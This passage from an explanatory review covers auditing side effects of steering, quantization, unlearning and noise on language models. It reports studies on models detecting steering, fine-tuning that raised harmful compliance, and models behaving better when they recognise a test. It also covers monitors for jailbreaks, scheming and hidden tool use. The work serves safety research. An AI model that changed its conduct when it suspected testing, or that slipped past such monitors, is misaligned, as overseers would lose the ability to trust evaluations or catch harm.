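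The trained detector works only for vectors that resemble those it was trained on. It missed nearly all vectors made by two different methods and rejected 94 percent of random ones. Rivera and Africa conclude that it is not a general anomaly detector. However, their training data included random vectors labeled "no injection", so the models had learned to ignore them. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that ordinary models recognize Gaussian noise.

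### Detection without resistance

Rivera and Africa tested whether models that detect steering also resist it. They steered five models with vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. The last two columns show how often the push succeeded, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Injections detected, original | Injections detected, trained | Steered to wrong answer, original | Steered to wrong answer, trained |
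|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Steering succeeded more often in every trained model, but part of the increase comes from fluency. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, so they could not contain the intended wrong answer, while the trained model kept writing clearly. The figures are therefore better evidence that detecting a vector did not help the models resist it than that it made them easier to mislead. The lack of resistance is not very surprising, since the training rewarded the models for reporting a vector and never for answering correctly despite it.

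The training also had a serious side effect. The next table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 100 harmful requests, with and without a vector that pushed it towards compliance.

| Version | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 2% | 4% | 13% | 19% |
| Trained to detect steering | 23% | 34% | 37% | 49% | 55% |

After the model was fine-tuned to detect steering, compliance rose from 1 to 23 percent even without steering. The rates come from a phrase search, but a 22-point change is too large to dismiss. At the highest strength, steering added another 32 points in the fine-tuned model, compared with 18 in the original. Rivera and Africa think that fine-tuning undid some of the earlier safety training, even though half of their data was ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's abilities. A comparison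 with the original model alone can't show whether learning to detect steering caused the damage or whether any fine-tuning of that length would have.

Training models to report tampering also reduced their ability, most severely in Gemma 2 9B, whose score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Applying the trained change at 90 percent of its strength kept detection intact but raised the score only to 33.2 percent.

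### Reactions that nobody asked for

All of these models were asked about their own state. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a model would react to steering without being asked. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant subjects while it answered everyday questions. In 3.8 percent of replies, the model broke off, started again and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

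The steered model seems to have corrected itself mostly in response to its own off-topic text. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic reply also corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases. A model can do this by noticing that it has wandered from the question, without detecting the steering vector. The off-topic text does not fully explain how the steered model then stayed on topic, but nothing suggests that the model had inferred it was being tested.

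In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) made sure the text gave models no clue that they had been steered. Each model first wrote about two invented "zones" without steering. The researchers then had it process the same text again, adding a vector for positive or negative feelings only during the passages about one zone. They switched the vector off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, the choice shifted in the direction of the steering. Switching off a vector therefore does not restore a model's original behaviour within the same conversation.

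This need not involve recognition either. In the three models tested, steering had about the same effect when the passages described another person's visit, so it probably changed how the models represented the zone. In a separate test, researchers told OLMo-2-32B that they had applied an unexplained "adjustment" and gave the model a tool to cancel it. The model used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering and 7 percent under random steering. It did act on its altered state, but it had been told about the alteration and given a way to undo it.

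### An experiment on conduct

In these studies, models recognized alterations when a prompt asked them to or after special training. None of the studies shows a model spontaneously changing its behavior because it takes an alteration as a sign that it is being tested.

A first experiment could test whether a model can use the clue. Researchers would give the model a chance to misbehave and add noise only while it processed an earlier, irrelevant passage, holding the text fixed as in Berg and Kaiser's design. In half of the prompts, they would tell the model that only testers use such noise, and in the other half that every copy in ordinary use has it. They would never ask the model whether it noticed any noise. Suppose the model misbehaves 20 percent of the time without noise under both statements, and noise lowers the rate to 12 percent under the first and 19 percent under the second. Damage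 from the noise should be about the same in both halves, so the 7-point difference would come from what the model took the noise to mean.

To show that a model does this spontaneously, the researchers would have to remove both statements. They could then compare doses just below and well above the level at which the model recognises noise. They could also include an odd but unaltered prompt, like the one Singh and colleagues used, to control for general strangeness. The decisive test would be to block the internal signal of recognition while leaving the noise in place. If the model then misbehaved as often as it does without noise, and blocking an unrelated signal of the same size did not have this effect, recognition would be the likely cause of the drop in misbehaviour.

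That step may be difficult. In the Gemma model trained to detect steering, disabling the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3 percent, so the signal may be spread too widely to remove without causing other damage.

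## How to audit an intervention for side effects

Developers can use one audit procedure for all five interventions, because each audit compares a model with an altered version of it on the same prompts. The order of the runs matters because each run rules out a simpler explanation for the next run's results.

### The runs, in order

The auditor first keeps everything except the intervention the same, including the original weights, the prompts, the software, the maximum reply length and the rule for picking each token (decoding). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which removes deliberate randomness, but some accidental randomness can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can therefore answer differently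 on different hardware, or when the software processes a request alongside different requests.

The choice of prompts matters as much, because a side effect can appear only on prompts that give the behaviour a chance to occur. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, including vague requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. A safety audit also needs harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak prompts, because some steering methods passed when tested with plain requests but failed with jailbreaks.

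The next step is two null runs, which should show no side effects. Running the original model a second time shows whether the software alone changes any answers. Running a version with a change too small to matter, such as Kaya's 8-bit copies, shows how many labels flip when the model is practically the same.

The auditor then runs the real intervention at several doses, below and above the intended one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that side effects generally grow with steering strength, so a shift that rises steadily with dose is more convincing evidence of a side effect than a single result. The highest doses can mislead, however, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't carry out any requests. After testing the doses, the auditor runs matched controls, which depend on the intervention.

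| Intervention | Change too small to matter | Doses | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 8-bit copy | 4 bits, plus half and double the rounding error | Reversed, shuffled or random errors of the same size |
| Steering | The vector at a hundredth of its strength | Several coefficients, in both directions | Random vectors of the same length |
| Unlearning | One training step | Several stages of the training | The same training with a harmless subject to forget |
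| Noise injection | Noise at a hundredth of its scale | Several scales | Fresh draws |
| Input perturbation | An extra space at the end | Several shares of characters changed | For rewording, as many random edits; for random edits, fresh draws |

Noise and random typing errors have no special pattern to test, so fresh draws show only how much the result depends on luck.

The auditor scores written answers because multiple-choice tests can miss damage to them. The auditor checks coherence first, so that broken text doesn't count as compliance or refusal, and then scores harmful compliance, over-refusal and ability. Last, a person labels a sample of the replies to check the automated judge. One original run, two nulls, four doses and six controls make 13 runs, so a set of 400 prompts produces 5,200 replies and four sets produce 20,800.

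Choosing the main dose and the main score before seeing any results limits false positives. Four doses and four scores make 16 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about one in twenty will look significant by chance. Retesting on new prompts also guards against chance findings. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, Kaya found that rounding seemed to make Qwen3-4B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less compliant by about the same amount. On new prompts, only Llama's shift remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

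### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to reduce over-refusal with a steering vector and tests it on 400 harmful requests. The original model complies with 60 of them and the steered model with 78. Of the 400 prompts, 30 changed from refusal to compliance and 12 changed from compliance to refusal, so

shift = (30 − 12) / 400 = 4.5 points

churn = (30 + 12) / 400 = 10.5 percent.

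In the null run, with the vector at a hundredth of its strength, the model switched from refusing to complying on 9 prompts and from complying to refusing on 8, a net change of one prompt.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, asks whether the 42 changes lean one way more than luck would explain. If the vector had no net effect, each changed prompt would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, and doubles the sum to allow for a lean in either direction:

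p = 2 · Σ C(42, k) / 2⁴², for k from 30 to 42.

This gives p = 0.008, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in fewer than one in a hundred audits. The 358 prompts with unchanged labels don't enter the calculation. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the shift is 1.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would compare 60 out of 400 with 78 out of 400 as if they came from different prompts, get a p of about 0.09, and dismiss the side effect as noise. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when a model gets half the questions right and 10 percent of the results switch between right and wrong, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. In one of their cases, a compressed Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy over several benchmarks, and the paired test gave a p of about 0.00002.

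They use a one-sided test, which looks only for losses of accuracy and would halve the p-value in the example. A two-sided test is usually better for refusal, because an intervention can also make a model too cautious. They also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the flips. An auditor can then check whether something changed with fewer questions, but the shift on those questions overstates the shift on the full set, so measuring a rate still requires the full set.

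The same statistics show how many prompts an audit needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift at the 5 percent level, the number is roughly

n = 7.85 · churn / shift².

With churn of 10.5 percent, a shift of 4.5 points needs about 400 prompts, and a shift of 2 points needs about 2,000.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that an intervention is harmless. To claim that two models behave alike, Kaya required the 90 percent interval for the shift to lie within 5 points of zero. With 400 prompts and the same churn, that interval extends about 2.7 points each way, so an observed shift of up to 2.3 points would pass. The 5-point margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and a developer with a very cautious model may want a much narrower margin.

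### What the controls change

McNemar's test shows that the steered model complies more often, but not that the vector's direction causes the increase. Suppose the developer also steers with six random vectors of the same length. The three possible outcomes below are also invented.

| Shifts under six random vectors, in points | Average | Real shift minus average |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5, −0.5, +1.0, 0.0, +2.0, −1.0 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
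| +4.0, +5.5, +3.5, +5.0, +5.0, +4.0 | +4.5 | 0.0 |
| +6.0, −5.5, +4.5, −3.0, +2.0, −4.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

With the first set of controls, the developer may conclude that this vector raises compliance with requests like these, and that most of the increase comes from its direction rather than its size. The evidence is moderate. If the real vector were no different from the random ones, it would still have the largest increase of the seven one time in seven. The developer would need at least 19 controls to reduce that chance to one in twenty. If random shifts follow a bell curve, another random vector's shift would fall between −2.8 and +3.8 points about 95 percent of the time, and the real shift of 4.5 points is a little outside that range.

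The conclusion is very different for the second set, where the control average is as large as the real shift. The side effect is just as real, with the same p of 0.008, and users of the steered model face the same risk. But any push of that size seems to cause it, so a new vector of the same length probably wouldn't help. The developer would do better to steer more weakly or make the model's refusals more robust. If the vector was meant to suppress evaluation awareness, the extra compliance would no longer be evidence that the unsteered model behaved well because it recognised a test.

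The third set shows why the average alone isn't enough. Subtracting it leaves 4.5 points, more than in the first case, but one of the random vectors moved the model further than the real one did. The random vectors' effects vary so widely that the developer can't tell whether the real vector's direction matters. Testing more random vectors would give a better estimate of that variation. The developer could also run the real vector at half strength and in reverse, as Kaya did with the rounding error, to check that the shift shrinks in the first test and changes sign in the second.

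### Labels that change on their own

Every figure in such an audit depends on labels, and the same request can get different labels on different runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly a model chooses tokens). Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

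| Requests whose label changed across five seeds | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Some of this instability comes from the small difference between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of unstable requests over all 20 runs fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Instability also depends on the subject of the request. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of the requests for copyrighted text were highly unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were, perhaps because safety training is clearer about self-harm.

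For the same model, a single reply agreed with the majority label of five replies 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Using three replies raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8 percent. All of these figures are somewhat too high, because the sampled replies were among the five that set the majority. One reply per prompt is therefore probably enough for an audit with greedy decoding, but people often use models at higher temperatures, where an audit needs several. The auditor should then reduce them to one label or one average per prompt before running McNemar's test, because five replies to each of 400 prompts are not 2,000 independent results.

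The judge also adds noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply with all five seeds for 154 requests, yet the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. For Llama, the judge labelled only 1 of 643 identical sets inconsistently. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1. An auditor can avoid this noise by running the judge with greedy decoding and giving identical replies the same label.

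A consistent bias is harder to remove. Larsen's second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89 percent of about 35,000 replies. But 940 replies that Claude labelled as compliance were labelled as refusals by Llama, and the reverse happened only six times. Larsen had no human labels to show which judge was right. Such a bias partly cancels out when two models are compared, unless the intervention produces more of the replies that the judge gets wrong. Kaya's judge, for instance, missed harm mostly in replies that the length limit had cut short.

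An auditor who checks only the pairs that the judge marked as changed would miss this problem. In the worked example, the auditor could label all 42 of those pairs and a random 50 of the 358 marked as unchanged, without knowing which model wrote which reply. Suppose the steered model had newly complied in two of those 50 and the judge had missed it. Each sampled pair stands for about seven, so the estimate is 14 missed cases, which would raise the shift from 4.5 to about 8 points. This estimate is very rough, since two cases in 50 are compatible with anything from about 2 to 49 in the full 358. If precision matters, the auditor has to label more of the pairs marked as unchanged.

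### Letting a model look for differences

The audit so far measures only the behaviours that someone thought to score. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the search for other changes in behaviour. Their pipeline groups prompts by meaning and collects the original and altered models' answers to every prompt in a group. A strong language model then compares 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how the two differ.

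Any two piles of text differ somehow, so most of the work lies in testing the description. A second language model reads it along with one answer to a prompt that played no part in writing it. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original. After many such answers, the pipeline calculates

AUC = P(score of an answer from the original > score of an answer from the altered model),

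where 0.5 means that the description is useless for telling the models apart and 1 means that it always works.

With 135 descriptions to test, about seven would pass a 5 percent threshold by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ 0.05 · i / M.

Every description up to that rank passes. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted descriptions should be false. The method is less strict than one that tries to exclude every false result, so it suits a search whose findings someone will check again.

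To test whether the pipeline finds real differences, the researchers gave one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a hidden instruction to adopt a persona and compared it with an uninstructed copy. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas, using only prompts about other subjects. In every run, at least one accepted description matched the persona, and on average 65 percent of the prompt groups produced a match. The average AUC was 0.94. This test is fairly easy, though, because the researchers picked personas that show clearly in open-ended answers, and an instruction to adopt one changes nearly everything a model writes, whereas real side effects are usually subtler.

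They then applied the pipeline to three real interventions. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs, with the average AUC in brackets.

| Intervention | Statements about values and personality (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions that invite false answers (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
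| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model was a Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it kept to the question better than the original base model and reasoned step by step. It also rejected harmful ideas more often and more readily described itself as an AI without goals of its own. Pope and colleagues suggest that these behaviors came from DeepSeek's own safety training. But the base model often wandered off the subject, so other kinds of further training might have produced some of the same differences.

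Knowledge editing meant to change only ten facts in Llama 3 8B also made the model repeatedly drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and describe entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

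For unlearning, Pope and colleagues used a Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. Its side effects appeared almost only on the Wikipedia openings, which concern named people and other entities. On these, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The best AUC was 0.644, so given one answer from each model, even the best description would correctly tell the two apart only about 64 percent of the time. The effect is mild, and low sensitivity doesn't explain this, because the unlearning test used 400 blind judgements per description, compared with 200 for knowledge editing and 120 for distillation. The counts in the table therefore understate how much more distillation changed the model.

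An accepted description helps tell two models apart, but some of its clauses may be false, and many descriptions combine several differences. The pipeline also cut answers off at 112 tokens, so it could miss text that becomes incoherent later, and on its own it can't show whether a random change of the same size would have had the same effect. The pipeline is most useful for finding new things to score. An auditor who learns that an edited model keeps mentioning Albania can count those mentions, then run the paired test and the matched controls on the count. At about $0.09 per description, a search over all 200 groups costs around $18, not including the computing needed to generate the answers.

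### Looking for abnormal activations

Steering, noise and rounding all move activations away from their usual values, so it is tempting to measure the movement and skip the answers. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The auditor runs the model on ordinary text, records the average activation μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how activations normally vary, and calculates for a new activation h

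d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This measures distance in units of normal variation. If activations usually vary by 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, moving them by 5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this distance helps to catch bad behaviour. They trained a guard model, which judges whether a conversation is safe, and then tested it on seven kinds of misconduct excluded from its training. They set the threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations.

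| Conversations flagged | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Flagging conversations by their distance from a set of ordinary ones caught some misconduct that the guard model had missed, but it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili, which the set did not include. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the set cut the false alarms to 7.6 percent without reducing the average detection rate. Once someone notices a kind of false alarm, then, a developer can fix it fairly easily.

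These results are weak evidence about altered models. Feng and colleagues measured the guard model's activations while it read finished conversations, including the bad replies. They didn't test whether abnormal activations in a steered or rounded model predict what that model will do. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) came closer by using a model's own internal features to spot unusual cases. Its detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

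A single average and covariance can also describe the normal region badly if it is curved. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, learned its shape from one billion activations that Llama models had produced on web text. They mixed each activation z with random noise ε,

z(t) = (1 − t)·z + t·ε,

and trained a separate network to work out ε − z from the mixture. Such a network learns what activations usually look like, because it can't separate the noise from the signal otherwise. Unlike the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through days and months, it needs no labels.

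Luo and colleagues mixed a steered activation half and half with noise and had the network remove the noise in 20 steps. This correction moved the activation back towards normal values while keeping much of its meaning. One steered model that had been repeating "the determination of the method for" wrote a readable sentence after the correction. Across several tasks, the correction gave a stronger steering effect at the same fluency, especially when the steering vector was at least as long as an ordinary activation. This is good evidence that unnatural activations cause some of the incoherence under strong steering.

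This result is not evidence that off-distribution states cause harmful behaviour. One of the steering vectors pushed a chat model towards an "evil" persona, and at equal fluency the model expressed that persona more strongly when its activations were corrected to look more natural. Such a correction can therefore make a harmful intervention work better. It also changes ordinary activations slightly, so a developer who uses it needs to audit the correction too.

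The same network could in principle score how unusual a state is, since it should make larger errors on activations unlike those it trained on. Luo and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it. Their network also processes one token at a time, so it might not detect an odd sequence of individually normal activations.

No study described here has shown that a high abnormality score predicts harmful behaviour in a steered, unlearned or rounded model, although distance from normal activations is associated with incoherent text. A low score does not rule out harmful behaviour either, since standard distance measures failed to reveal the pathways that Liu and Chen had planted. Across the vectors that Ong and colleagues tested, similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. This conflicts with the close relationship that Li and colleagues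 reported for nine traits, possibly because the two groups used different models, vectors and requests. A developer could use any of these scores to decide which copies to test first, but would still have to read their answers.

### Prompts nobody tried

Even a careful audit covers a tiny part of what users will ask. If an altered model shows no new failures on 400 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, or 750 failures in 100,000 similar requests. The audit gives no bound for different requests, such as those in another language or deep in a long conversation. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 replies per model, but from only 96 prompts.

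The choice of prompts can easily hide an effect. For example, an audit of the Harry Potter model that used only the 135 groups of statements about values and personality would have found nothing. Pope and colleagues suggest choosing new prompts during the audit, focusing on areas where the two models have already differed. This should find narrow effects sooner, but the auditor would need a separate random sample to estimate how common they are.

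Attackers search for the rare prompts that work. A paired shift measured on typical requests doesn't limit what such a search can find, so a developer who expects attacks has to rerun them on the altered model with as much effort as on the original.
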